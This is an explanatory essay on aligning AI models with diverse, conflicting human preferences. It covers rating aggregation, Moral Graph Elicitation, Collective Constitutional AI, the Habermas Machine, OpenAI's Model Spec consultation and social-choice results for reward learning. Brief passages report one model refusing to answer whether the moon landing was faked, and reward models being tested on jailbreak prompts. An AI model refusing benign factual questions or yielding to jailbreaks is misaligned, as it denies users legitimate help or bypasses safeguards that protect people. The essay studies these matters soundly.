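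Even when a model is prompted for answers that reflect "diverse values", its output determines which differences annotators can choose between. If no candidate answer suggests talking to the patient's eldest son first, no annotator can choose that option. The insurer could reduce this problem by letting annotators write their own answer when no candidate is acceptable.

### Testing whether disagreement is worth keeping

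In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained models on the same ratings processed in different ways. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through the crowdwork site Prolific. Each person read five exchanges on gender-related topics, written with a language model that had no safety filter, and rated them for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. On average, three people rated each exchange, and their ratings differed in about 85% of cases. About a fifth of the answers rated emotionally aware were also rated toxic.

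Men had 18% lower odds than women of rating an answer as toxic, after adjusting for age, politics and other characteristics. If a woman had an even chance of calling an answer toxic, a similar man would have a chance of about 45%. The odds of giving a better rating for emotional awareness were 27% higher for conservatives than for liberals, and 44% higher for Black participants than for White participants.

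Ali and colleagues then trained seven small open models whose safety restrictions had been removed. They mostly used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored the toxicity of the new answers from 0 to 1. Two human experts checked 50 answers and agreed with the scores 85% of the time. The table gives the average fall in toxicity compared with the same models before this training.

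| How the developers handled disagreement | Fall in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Kept every rating | 0.242 |
| Averaged the ratings and rounded | 0.229 |
| Took the majority vote | 0.158 |
| Kept one rater's rating | 0.146 |
| Kept only unanimous cases | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating therefore reduced toxicity by roughly 53% more than majority voting did. Five-point ratings reduced it by about 22% more than yes-or-no ratings (0.242 against 0.198). However, the researchers created the yes-or-no ratings by converting the five-point ratings and dropping the neutral ones, so that comparison mixes the effect of a coarser scale with the effect of less data. The training algorithm mattered more than either choice. When the researchers trained for toxicity and emotional awareness together, direct preference optimization reduced toxicity about eight times as much as GRPO.

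Having more data may also explain part of the 53%, because keeping every rating seems to give the model more examples than keeping one label per answer. But averaging also produces one label per answer, and it did nearly as well as keeping every rating, which suggests that dissenting ratings contain useful information. The result doesn't show that a developer has to keep disagreement intact, since averaging blends the minority's ratings into a single number.

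The experiment provides little evidence about fairness, because nobody asked the outvoted raters whether the new models served them better. Lower toxicity might please the two carers, but it would not help a minority who wanted blunter answers about their prognosis.

The researchers also trained models on one group's ratings at a time. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. On emotional awareness, models trained on White raters' ratings scored about 0.05 higher than models trained on Black raters', and models trained on liberals' ratings scored higher than models trained on conservatives' by about the same amount. GPT-4o-mini scored emotional awareness, and its standard may be closer to that of White and liberal raters, so these gaps don't show that their ratings are better for training.

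### Moral Graph Elicitation

Klingefjord and colleagues try to collect people's values directly, because ratings of finished answers do not show what a person was looking for. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they define values as criteria for choosing that are not merely a means to something else. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend may check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate talk, but only the second criterion reflects a value. In the health case, their method, Moral Graph Elicitation, would work as follows.

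1. **Interview.** A chatbot shows a participant the woman's question about stopping chemotherapy and asks what an AI should consider in answering it. If the participant replies with a slogan such as "life is sacred", the chatbot asks about a meaningful choice the participant once made and what they paid attention to.
2. **Value card.** The chatbot condenses the conversation into a card with a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to. "Honesty" can produce several cards. One person who values honesty may attend to the limits of the evidence, and another to how the listener could misunderstand.
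3. **Judgment of wisdom.** Participants compare two cards for the same situation and say which is wiser. A value counts as wiser if someone who learned to choose by it would no longer need the other one there. For example, a card about finding out what the patient is ready to hear, and then telling her the truth, might replace a card about simply stating the facts.
4. **Graph.** Each card becomes a point, and each judgment becomes an arrow from the less wise card to the wiser one, labelled with the situation. A developer could then look up a situation and train the model on the cards that the arrows lead to.

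The graph can therefore recommend plain facts for a patient comparing two drugs and more caution for one who has just heard her diagnosis. A vote on general principles would force a choice between them. Klingefjord and colleagues also object that averaging keeps the middle of current opinion and discards what some people have learned from experience.

They tried the method with a representative sample of 500 Americans on three deliberately divisive questions, including a request for advice about abortion. About 89% of participants felt well represented, and 89% considered the final graph fair even if their own value was not judged the wisest. Values from women who had sought advice about abortion themselves often ranked at the top, although nobody had named these women as experts in advance.

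These results show that people liked the process, but not whether they would like what a model trained on the graph says, because Klingefjord and colleagues left that training to future work. The interview also favours some kinds of conviction over others. A participant who believes that no machine should ever discuss ending treatment holds a rule about what everyone may do, but the chatbot will ask them to turn it into an account of what they notice when they choose. If participants disagree about which card is wiser, someone still has to decide how to count the arrows.

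The method is least suited to conflicts in which one side's gain is another's loss, as its designers acknowledge. The insurer's budget creates this kind of conflict, because finding a wiser card doesn't provide the money for both chemotherapy and a stranger's operation. All three designers later joined a larger group, including Tan Zhi-Xuan and Iason Gabriel, to write *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), whose subtitle proposes "Co-Aligning AI and Institutions with Thick Models of Value". Including institutions makes sense in the health case, because an assistant could follow the wisest card about hospice and still work for an insurer that pays for hospice but not for a night nurse at home.

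### Demographic groups as stand-ins for values

People of the same age, sex or ethnicity disagree a great deal, so ratings collected from a group don't amount to a single group view. Ali and colleagues measured agreement about toxicity within groups, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Every group scored between 0.33 and 0.44. A model trained on "what women think" would therefore conflict with the views of many women. Zhang and colleagues also found people with opposite values in each country they surveyed.

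Demographic data are still useful for checking who is missing. When White participants chose the model in a PRISM test, other people were worse off, a loss that the overall average had hidden. An insurer can use such data to recruit a varied panel and to check who is dissatisfied afterwards, without inferring from a patient's ethnicity how she wants to hear about hospice.

### Stated values and actual choices

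Before their conversations, PRISM's participants rated how important it was that a model be factual, creative, safe and so on. These ratings correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for preferring a particular answer. Kirk and colleagues caution that the topics, the models and the task design may explain part of the weak correlation. For example, if all four answers are factual, a person who cares most about facts must choose on some other basis.

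When patients' statements and choices conflict, the choices are not always the better guide, since months of reassurance from an assistant can change which answers a patient prefers. Moral Graph Elicitation uses questions about choices people have really made, which should discourage empty slogans, but people can misremember their choices. The insurer would do better to show patients where their statements and choices differ and ask them which should count. Group discussion offers another chance to do this.

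### Simulated respondents

Interviewing thousands of people is slow and expensive. Community Alignment paid its annotators $28 to $90 an hour. A developer could instead ask a language model to answer as a 60-year-old nurse or a devout Catholic, and get a thousand replies in an afternoon. Kirk and colleagues note that the cost of human feedback already gives researchers a reason to simulate people.

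The survey by Zhang and colleagues gives a reason to distrust such panels. If 21 models all lean towards the same values by default, a simulated public may do so too, and adding more models won't correct it. A developer can use prompts to get more varied answers, but needs to survey real people to learn how many hold each view.

Even a good automated judge does a narrower job than a respondent. On answers written for the survey, the GPT-4o judge tested by Zhang and colleagues identified which answer better expressed a given value about 80 to 90% of the time. Recognising a religious answer is much easier than predicting whether a particular Catholic would want one from her insurer. Simulated patients could help the insurer find confusing questions before it pays real patients to answer them. They should not replace real patients, who can report something the developer didn't anticipate and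 object if the insurer misrepresents them.

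## Turning disagreement into shared rules by deliberation

The insurer could ask its panel, for example, whether the assistant should mention hospice to patients who ask about stopping chemotherapy. If 60% say yes, the insurer still doesn't know whether the other 40% would accept a narrower rule. In deliberation, participants hear one another's reasons before they decide. A nurse might say that families often call a hospice too late for it to help much. A patient might reply that advice about hospice sounds like cost-cutting when it comes from an insurer. The panel could end up supporting a rule that nobody proposed at the start, under which the assistant explains hospice when a patient asks about alternatives and tells the patient that the insurer saves money if she chooses hospice.

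Polls record the opinions people already have. The essay *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) notes that they usually cover only a few judgments, leave no room to discuss other views, and can give different results when the wording changes. Its example of successful deliberation is the redesign of the American system for allocating donated kidneys. In the early 2000s, critics asked whether the existing rules discriminated against older people and ignored medical urgency. Patients, doctors and advocates argued over the trade-offs in many rounds of consultation, which led to a new algorithm that weighs ten variables. Doctors and patient groups widely praised the algorithm, but the process took 20 years.

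The political scientist James Fishkin describes a "trilemma" between including many people, giving them an equal say and having them think carefully. A national vote achieves the first two but involves little discussion. A small assembly can give its members an equal say and time to think, but leaves out nearly everyone else. Deliberative technology is software meant to ease this trade-off by collecting, sorting or summarising the views of more people than a human moderator could handle.

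### From a population's will to a system's conduct

In *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) describe how deliberation software could connect what a population wants to what a powerful system does. Following Thomas Hobbes, they treat a person's will as the preference that remains at the end of deliberation and leads to action, and they extend this to the person's considered judgments about all possible futures. They represent the "will of humanity" as a table of everyone's judgments, with one row for each person.

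An "alignment system" estimates this table by asking people, combines the rows, and uses the result to choose actions that bring the future closer to what people want. Because the table changes over time, the system has to keep asking. Konya and colleagues hope that better AI will improve the deliberation, which will in turn keep the AI under control. The same method can apply locally, so the insurer would need to ask only the people its assistant affects.

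The loop depends on a rule for combining the rows, and Konya and colleagues deliberately take no position on which rule is right. The table also has far more entries than anyone could ask about, and nobody has considered judgments about every possible future, so a real system would have to predict most entries from a few answers. This makes the proposal more like Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition than it first appears, although it starts from judgments that people would act on now. Konya and colleagues describe their solutions as sketches or even hypotheses.

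### Collective Constitutional AI

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, ran a small version of this loop in 2023. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) believe that this work produced the first language model trained on principles collected from the public.

They recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and region, but could not balance the sample by race with the survey company's tools. They also screened out people who had never read about generative AI or discussed it with family or friends, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.

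The participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied 21 initial statements, seven inspired by Anthropic's existing principles. Participants had to vote on 30 statements before they could add one. They cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements. The researchers kept 275 of these after removing duplicate, nonsensical, offensive or irrelevant ones.

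Polis sorts participants who vote alike into groups, and in this case it found two, one nearly twice as large as the other. Huang and colleagues ranked each statement by its "group-aware consensus", which is the estimated share of one group that agrees with it multiplied by the estimated share of the other. Suppose one group is exactly twice as large as the other. A statement that 86% of each group supports scores 0.86 × 0.86, or 0.74. A statement supported by 98% of the larger group and 62% of the smaller one also has 86% support overall, but it scores only 0.61. The cut-off turned out to be 0.723, so the first statement would enter the constitution and the second would not.

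*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule, because principles chosen by most participants would govern everyone. Multiplying the groups' agreement rates weakens this criticism, since a group that mostly rejects a statement can keep it out. However, this protects only groups large enough for Polis to detect. If 5% of the people in each group strongly oppose a statement and everyone else supports it, the score is still 0.90. A group also cannot get a principle it needs into the constitution if the other group objects.

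The researchers then merged similar statements and rewrote them as instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." They trained one model on this Public constitution and another on Anthropic's own, called the Standard constitution. In this method, constitutional AI, a language model compares pairs of answers using the written principles, which replaces some of the human comparisons used in RLHF. Everything else about the two models was the same, including the human feedback on helpfulness.

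About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility, including for people with disabilities. Its principles also more often described what the model should do, whereas Anthropic's focused on what the model should avoid.

| Measure | Public model | Standard model |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% correct | 72.4% correct |
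| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% correct | 85.2% correct |
| Helpfulness, rated by people | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness, rated by people | 0 | 22 |

The difference in helpfulness was within the margin of error. The Standard model was slightly more harmless, a difference that was only just statistically significant and equivalent to winning about 53 of every 100 comparisons. The Public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a test that asks questions without giving enough information to answer them and checks whether the model relies on stereotypes. The improvement was comparatively large for disability.

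The Public model's answers to political survey questions were less like Americans' answers than the Standard model's were, by two to three percentage points across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the Public model's more frequent refusals to give a political opinion, which probably follow from the public's request for impartiality. It answered contested questions of fact more readily than the Standard model. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the scientific evidence, while the Standard model refused to answer. So a model can follow the public's principles and still sound less like the public, because people may not want a chatbot to share their opinions.

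The experiment shows that principles from the public need not make a model less capable. It does not show that public participation reduced the bias, since a company could write the same principles about impartiality without asking anyone. Huang and colleagues did not measure how closely the model followed each principle, and *C3AI* (2025), a later study of how to write and test constitutions, still described this as an open question for models trained in this way. Participants voted on strangers' statements, mostly without seeing the reasons behind them, and did not discuss anything with each other. Huang and colleagues suggest that real deliberation might produce a more considered result.

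### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind's "Habermas Machine" collects people's reasons and lets them respond to a draft. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. If the insurer used it for the hospice rule, a discussion among five people would run as follows.

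1. Each person privately writes a short opinion with reasons. In the experiments these averaged 65 words.
2. A language model drafts 16 statements that might express the group's common ground.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, based on what that person wrote. A voting rule called the Schulze method combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. Near-identical drafts do not split the vote under this rule.
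4. The system repeats the drafting and selection to produce several winners, and the five people rank these themselves.
5. Everyone privately criticises the statement that came first. The system uses the criticisms to write new versions, and the group ranks those too.
6. The participants choose between the best first draft and the best revision.

The process takes about 15 minutes per question. The system works like a mediator who meets each party alone and then makes a proposal, so the participants never talk to each other.

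To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and gave one member of each the job of writing the statement. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. The human mediators had some training and could earn a bonus, but they were not professionals. They also could not revise their statements after criticism, although the comparison used the machine's unrevised statements too. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at fairly summarising the opinions or including the minority's view.

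The criticism helped. Participants chose the revised statement over the first one between 64% and 68% of the time. In a separate experiment, the system wrote revisions with and without access to the criticisms, and participants gave higher rankings to the ones that used them.

Groups also became less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured the gap between the shares of a group that agreed and disagreed with a fixed position, such as "Taxes are too high". A group split four to one has a gap of 60 percentage points. After deliberation, the gap was about eight points wider on average, roughly as if one person had joined the majority in every fifth discussion among five people. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. When people only read and rated each other's opinions, without a mediator, the gap did not change.

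The effect is moderate, and participants reported no change in their view in 60% of rounds. It may also come from mediation in general rather than from AI. In an exploratory analysis, Tessler and colleagues found similar convergence when the human mediator had written the preferred statement.

The results for minorities are mixed. People in the minority made up 29% of a group on average, and a text analysis suggested that the first statements gave their opinions the same weight. After the criticisms, that weight rose to 36%. But people's own positions moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority. A patient in the minority in the hospice debate might find more of her reasons in the final text and still see other members of the group abandon her position.

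Tessler and colleagues repeated the experiment with 200 people who matched the UK population, in three weekly sessions on nine political questions. Participants again became less divided. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, while views on Brexit did not change. Participants heard no expert testimony, a standard part of a citizens' assembly, and the machine cannot check facts. The same team ran both experiments with the same system, so a test by outsiders would give stronger evidence.

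### Objections to machine mediation

Some critics object to the machine's goal. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argues that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should aim at consensus, and that a system that searches for agreement may conflict with people's freedom to reason together. Palomo Hernández adds that the choice of training data, optimisation target and voting rule already reflects a view of what deliberation is for. Palomo Hernández and Oleart also warn that technical solutions can make political conflicts look like neutral problems. In the insurer's case, a well-drafted statement about hospice could distract everyone from asking why the budget does not cover a night nurse.

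Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe a disagreement, and that people may endorse it because the process was fair. That answers part of the objection, but the machine still selects the statement it predicts people will endorse. Someone who thinks the panel should send the insurer a clear protest has no special reason to want the most widely acceptable text.

Private mediation may also lose some benefits of in-person discussion. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should support the human and relational side of deliberation. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that participants miss the chance to read each other's expressions and form relationships. But a shy patient who would say nothing in a room with three oncologists can write her opinion in private.

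*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, a follow-up by members of the same team, discusses another risk of the predicted rankings. Language models may misread people who do not write in standard English. If the system misjudges what such a patient would support, it may discard the draft she would have liked best before she can see it or vote on it.

Larger groups would also need more of people's time, even if the machine could summarise thousands of opinions in seconds. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that participants still have to read, write and return as the discussion develops. It proposes delegating deliberation to AI representatives. This could save people a lot of time, but a patient whose representative listens for her will not hear the nurse's reasons, so those reasons can't change her mind.

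### OpenAI's public input on its Model Spec

In August 2025, OpenAI published *Collective alignment*, which reports the results of a public consultation on its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. About 1,000 people living in 19 countries took part. About a third of them lived in the United States, and all of them could read English.

Without reading the Model Spec, each participant ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 requests on which people might reasonably differ, and explained their choices. OpenAI then had a language model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with its ranking about 80% of the time. If this figure counts pairs of answers, a random ranking would agree half the time. OpenAI notes that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how its model applied the document, so the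 80% does not measure agreement with the text alone.

Participants largely agreed on honesty, fairness and objectivity. They disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI tried two ways of turning these disagreements into amendments. In one, a researcher read the responses. In the other, an automated process proposed changes and tested whether they brought the model's rankings closer to the participants'. OpenAI's internal reviewers then decided what to adopt.

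OwnYourAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), a summary by an AI consultancy, reports one of the adopted changes. The old text allowed "general" persuasive political content. The new text defines this as content for a broad or unspecified audience, whichever politician or party it concerns, and still forbids exploiting the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them.

The same summary reports two proposals that OpenAI did not adopt. Many participants wanted the model to write political content tailored to particular audiences, but OpenAI considered the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale too great. A large share also supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI said this matched its earlier intentions, but deferred the change because it needed more research and safeguards.

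OpenAI had a reasonable argument for its caution about political content. Participants judged single answers and were not asked to consider what might happen if millions of people received tailored propaganda. OpenAI could have filled this gap through deliberation, by explaining the danger to participants, letting them question experts and then asking them again. If they had still wanted tailored content, the company would have had to overrule a considered judgment instead of a first reaction. OpenAI did not check even the amendments it adopted with the people whose answers had inspired them.

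The exercise followed pilot studies with around 1,000 people, which OpenAI mentioned in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* in February 2025. A later post, *Our approach to the Model Spec*, lists collective alignment among the public feedback mechanisms OpenAI is investing in. OpenAI can still decline whatever the public proposes, because it has not agreed to be bound by a citizens' body.

### How organisers influence the result

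In each of these exercises, the organisers made choices that could change the outcome, even if they tried to be neutral.

| Exercise | Who set the questions | Who filtered the proposals | Who wrote the final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | Researchers supplied the first statements, then participants added their own | Researchers removed 852 statements and chose the cut-off | Researchers merged and reworded the winners |
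| Habermas Machine | Researchers vetted questions that a language model had generated | The system discarded drafts it predicted people would rank lower | The system, after participants' criticism |
| OpenAI's consultation | OpenAI selected the requests and generated the answers | OpenAI's internal reviewers | OpenAI |

Huang and colleagues think their 21 opening statements made little difference because people could vote on 275 statements in total. This is plausible, but testing it would take a second group of participants who started with different statements.

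Their cut-off probably mattered more. They chose it so that the public's constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's, which made the two models easier to compare. But the threshold, 0.723, was only slightly above the median score of 0.70, so whether a statement with roughly average support was included could depend on how many ideas Anthropic's constitution contained.

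The moderators also removed "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant, because the model had no way to report anything. Participants therefore never voted on a question of values that was excluded for a technical reason. The question has since become practical, because an AI agent that can send email could report illegal activity.

Huang and colleagues published the anonymised votes and their code, so outsiders can check some of these choices. For example, they can move the cut-off and see which principles change. It is harder to tell how participants would have voted on different statements. The insurer could reduce the problem by asking two independent teams to turn the same votes into rules and showing participants both versions. If the teams produced different rules on hospice, that would show that the rules depended on the choice of team as well as on the panel's opinions.

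The Habermas Machine has an advantage here because participants can object to the wording before the process ends. But they can object only to a text that answers the organisers' question. A panel asked how the assistant should discuss hospice may never get to say that an insurer should not run such an assistant at all.

### Agreement through reasons or through vague wording

The patients' association, the oncologists and the insurer would all sign a statement that the assistant should discuss the end of treatment "honestly and with compassion", but none would have to change its position to do so, since each already thinks its preferred answer is honest and compassionate. If the nurse convinces the oncologists that patients hear about hospice too late, and they accept that the assistant may explain it, the group has resolved part of its disagreement.

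High support for a general statement, such as that a chatbot should be respectful, does not show whether people agree on what it requires in practice. *Agora* (2026), which uses AI characters to teach people how to find consensus, warns in its scoring rubric that a statement such as "the wage should be fair" may be popular but of low quality. A system that searches for the most widely endorsed statement could favour such wording, as could a voting rule that rewards support from every group. Huang and colleagues found that participants were seldom evenly split on a statement, and took this as a sign of common ground, but they also acknowledge that people may agree on a general principle and disagree about how to apply it.

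The evidence on the Habermas Machine is somewhat more encouraging. Outside judges found its statements clearer than the human mediators', which suggests it did not succeed mainly by being vague. More importantly, Tessler and colleagues measured division on the same positions before and after the discussion, so vague group statements could not by themselves have produced the convergence. However, the measurements do not show whether people changed their views because of a good argument or because they saw what the group seemed to think.

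Accepting a statement also doesn't require believing it. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* defines common ground as propositions that people accept for the purposes of a conversation, and suggests that a useful result could be "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y". In that case, the hospice panel would agree that the assistant must never invent survival figures, and record that its members disagree about whether the assistant may recommend stopping treatment.

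Vague agreements can be useful among people who will keep talking. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) observes that diplomats deliberately leave some clauses open so that states with different interests can sign. If a dispute arises, the states can negotiate again, but a language model has to settle the meaning each time it answers. When the woman asks about chemotherapy at midnight, the assistant has to interpret "with compassion", and its training data or the insurer's instructions may determine how it does so, rather than anything the panel decided. Research reviewed in *C3AI* found that a few general principles can make a model relatively harmless, but specific ones work better for controlling the finer details of its behaviour.

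Before training the assistant on a rule the panel has agreed to, the insurer could test the rule by showing members ten concrete questions from patients, each with several possible answers. Each member would say separately which answers the rule permits. If nearly all of them choose the same answers, the rule means roughly the same thing to everyone, even if a Catholic and a secular patient support it for different reasons. If each side chooses the answers it wanted at the start, the members agree on the rule's wording but not on its meaning. They could then discuss the cases that divide them, or ask the insurer for an assistant that gives different patients different answers.

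## Combining conflicting preferences by a formal rule

Suppose the insurer's panel still disagrees after three weekends of discussion, and the insurer wants one assistant that treats every patient alike. The insurer then needs an aggregation rule, a formal rule that turns many people's preferences into one choice or ranking. Reasonable rules can produce different results from the same preferences.

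Suppose a panel of 100 people ranks three possible answers to the woman who asks about stopping chemotherapy. Answer A describes what each course would mean and leaves the choice to her. Answer B recommends hospice and explains why in one sentence. Answer C is B without that sentence. Sixty members want to leave the choice to the patient, so they rank the answers A, B, C. Forty want the assistant to give advice, so they rank them B, C, A. Suppose we also know how much each member values each answer, from 0 to 1.

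| Answer | Utility for each of the sixty | Utility for each of the forty | Total utility | Borda points | Utility for the worse-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 60 | 120 | 0 |
| B | 0.2 | 1 | 52 | 140 | 0.2 |
| C | 0 | 0.9 | 36 | 40 | 0 |

The Borda count gives an answer two points for each person who ranks it first and one for each person who ranks it second. B wins this count and is the best single answer for the worse-off group. But A has the highest total utility and beats each of the others by 60 votes to 40, so someone has to decide which of these criteria matters most.

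### The voting rule hidden in preference learning

If a developer trains an ordinary reward model on this panel's comparisons, B gets the highest reward. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that standard preference learning, which trains the reward model in RLHF, ranks answers by their Borda count, although nobody chose that rule.

Suppose all 100 members compare every pair once. A beats B 60 times, A beats C 60 times, and B beats C all 100 times. No set of three rewards can reproduce these results exactly. The best fit puts B's reward 0.31 above A's and A's 1.24 above C's. With these rewards, the model predicts that A beats B 42 times in 100, A beats C 78 times and B beats C 82 times. All three predictions are wrong, but they add up to the right total of wins for each answer, which is its Borda points: 120 for A, 140 for B and 40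 for C.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. At the best fit, every answer *y* satisfies

average over *z* of 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z))) = average over *z* of the share of people who prefer *y* to *z*,

where *z* runs over the answers that *y* might face. The right side is the Borda count, written as an average. The left side rises whenever r(y) rises, so the answer with the higher Borda count must have the higher reward.

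The result holds only if the developer draws pairs uniformly at random, has unlimited data, and uses a reward model that can give each answer any number. In the example, A and B would tie if the developer showed people that pair twice as often as each of the others, and A would win if it showed the pair even more often. Cleaning the labels can also change the winner. Halpern and colleagues note that developers often replace people's judgments with the majority vote on each pair before training. This produces the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win, and A wins under that rule.

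An engineer could therefore change the assistant's advice on hospice by changing a sampling schedule. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls this "the hidden ballot in the loss function".

None of these rules takes into account how strongly people feel. If the sixty valued B at 0.9 instead of 0.2, every comparison would have the same result, but B's total utility would be 94 against A's 60. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that learns a single score from such comparisons can always rank the options by average utility. They imagine a college-admissions chatbot. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for poorer students. Training on users' feedback makes the chatbot mention the grants less often, which helps most users slightly but hurts a few badly.

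The same thing can happen when a developer combines two goals instead of two groups. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on a dataset in which annotators had judged some answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They tested the models on "jailbreaks", prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained only on harmlessness scored the harmful answer higher for about 4% of the prompts, compared with 25% for the model trained on both kinds of judgment.

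Halpern and colleagues report that collecting two comparisons from each annotator, instead of one, can reveal enough about the mix of preferences to optimise other goals, such as fairness between groups. This result depends on assumptions about how people's preferences relate to features of the answers.

### Choosing the rule openly

A developer who trains one model on conflicting judgments uses some rule to combine them, even if unintentionally. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should choose this rule deliberately. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, has compared such rules since the 1950s, so developers would not need to rediscover the rules' faults.

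Conitzer and colleagues expect the system to be fairer, because more people's views count; more accurate on questions of fact, because a varied group is less likely to miss something important; and more widely accepted. The first two benefits depend on the panel as well as the rule, since the rule can only combine the views of people the insurer asked.

In one version of the proposal, several people rank the same answers, an explicit rule combines their rankings into one, and the reward model learns from the combined ranking. The insurer could then publish the rule and explain why it chose the Borda count over majority contests, or the reverse. In another version, a model learns to predict the ratings of people with different characteristics. The developer then combines the predicted ratings of a sample that represents everyone the system affects.

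*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) observes that developers rarely use social choice mechanisms in RLHF and resolve disagreement among annotators only implicitly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* lists several methods with explicit rules but warns that some of the work connecting them to social choice is still in preprint.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

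The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for combining people's rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking can meet all five of these conditions.

1. The rule works whatever rankings people submit.
2. The collective ranking is complete and consistent. If it puts A above B and B above C, it puts A above C.
3. If everybody prefers one answer to another, the collective ranking does too.
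4. The order of two answers depends only on how people rank those two. Economists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives.
5. No one person's preferences always decide the result.

The Borda count fails the fourth condition. If the panel considers only A and B, A wins 60 to 40. If somebody adds C, B wins 140 to 120, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. Majority contests meet the fourth condition but can fail the second, because majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

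The theorem concerns rankings, so it does not apply to a developer who knows people's utilities on a common scale and adds them up, or to a rule that chooses a lottery over answers instead of ranking them. It does not show that aligning a system with many people is impossible, or that all rules are equally bad. For rankings, Conitzer and colleagues draw the usual conclusion that the fourth condition should be weakened. That seems a small loss compared with letting one member overrule the other 99.

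Weakening it leaves many rules to choose from, and they can give different results. Conitzer and colleagues describe an example with 23 voters and three options in which three well-known voting methods each produce a different winner. Arrow's theorem doesn't show which rule to choose, so the insurer would have to decide which faults to accept.

### When everybody agrees and the reward model does not

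When each answer can be given any score independently of the others, preference learning at least preserves unanimous preferences. But real reward models also have to score answers nobody has compared, so they base scores on features that many answers share and can't set each score independently. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024), by Luise Ge and co-authors, shows that such a model can rank two answers in the wrong order even if every annotator agrees which is better.

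In a toy version, the reward depends only on how many sentences of an answer argue for hospice. A has none, B has five and C has four. Training sets one weight, the reward for each such sentence. At a weight of zero, each comparison pushes the weight in proportion to the vote margin times the difference in sentence count. A's 20-vote margins over B and C push it down by 20 × 5 = 100 and 20 × 4 = 80. The unanimous vote for B over C pushes it up by only 100 × 1 = 100, because the two answers differ by one sentence. The weight ends up negative, so C gets a higher reward than B, although all 100 people prefer B to C.

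In this toy example, the model could represent the ranking held by the forty but not the one held by the sixty. The theorem covers a harder case, in which the model could represent each person's preferences separately and the failure arises only from combining them. The theorem applies to rewards that are weighted sums of features, and to a family of training objectives that includes the standard one. Halpern and colleagues report that Hollender and Kraiczy extended it to richer models. The theorem shows that such failures can occur, but not how often they do in practice.

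Ge and co-authors fix the problem with a version of the Copeland rule. It considers only rankings that the model can represent and that respect every unanimous preference. It then puts the answer that wins the most majority contests as high as possible, then the next, and so on. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) proposes another algorithm and reports that, on synthetic and real preference data, it violated unanimous and majority preferences less often than the standard linear model. Making this algorithm efficient for large numbers of answers is an open problem.

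### Protecting the worst-off group

The insurer might care more about the group that does worst than about the average. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) shows why a single reward serves some groups badly. A reward learned from everyone's feedback averages the groups' preferences. The distance between that reward and what one group wants is at least proportional to (1 − the group's share of the feedback) multiplied by a measure of how distinctive the group's preferences are, so small groups with unusual preferences have the most to lose. In an experiment based on film reviews, most of the simulated users wanted positive text and a minority wanted concise text. The model trained on a single reward wrote very positive text but did not make it concise.

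Their alternative first sorts annotators into groups by how they judge answers, without needing to know who they are, and learns a reward for each group. It then looks for the policy (the model's chance of giving each answer) that solves

max over π of min over groups *u* of [average r_u under π − τ × drift from the starting model],

where π is the policy, r_u is group *u*'s reward, and τ is the weight of the usual penalty for drifting. The approach follows the egalitarian idea that a society should be judged by how its worst-off members fare.

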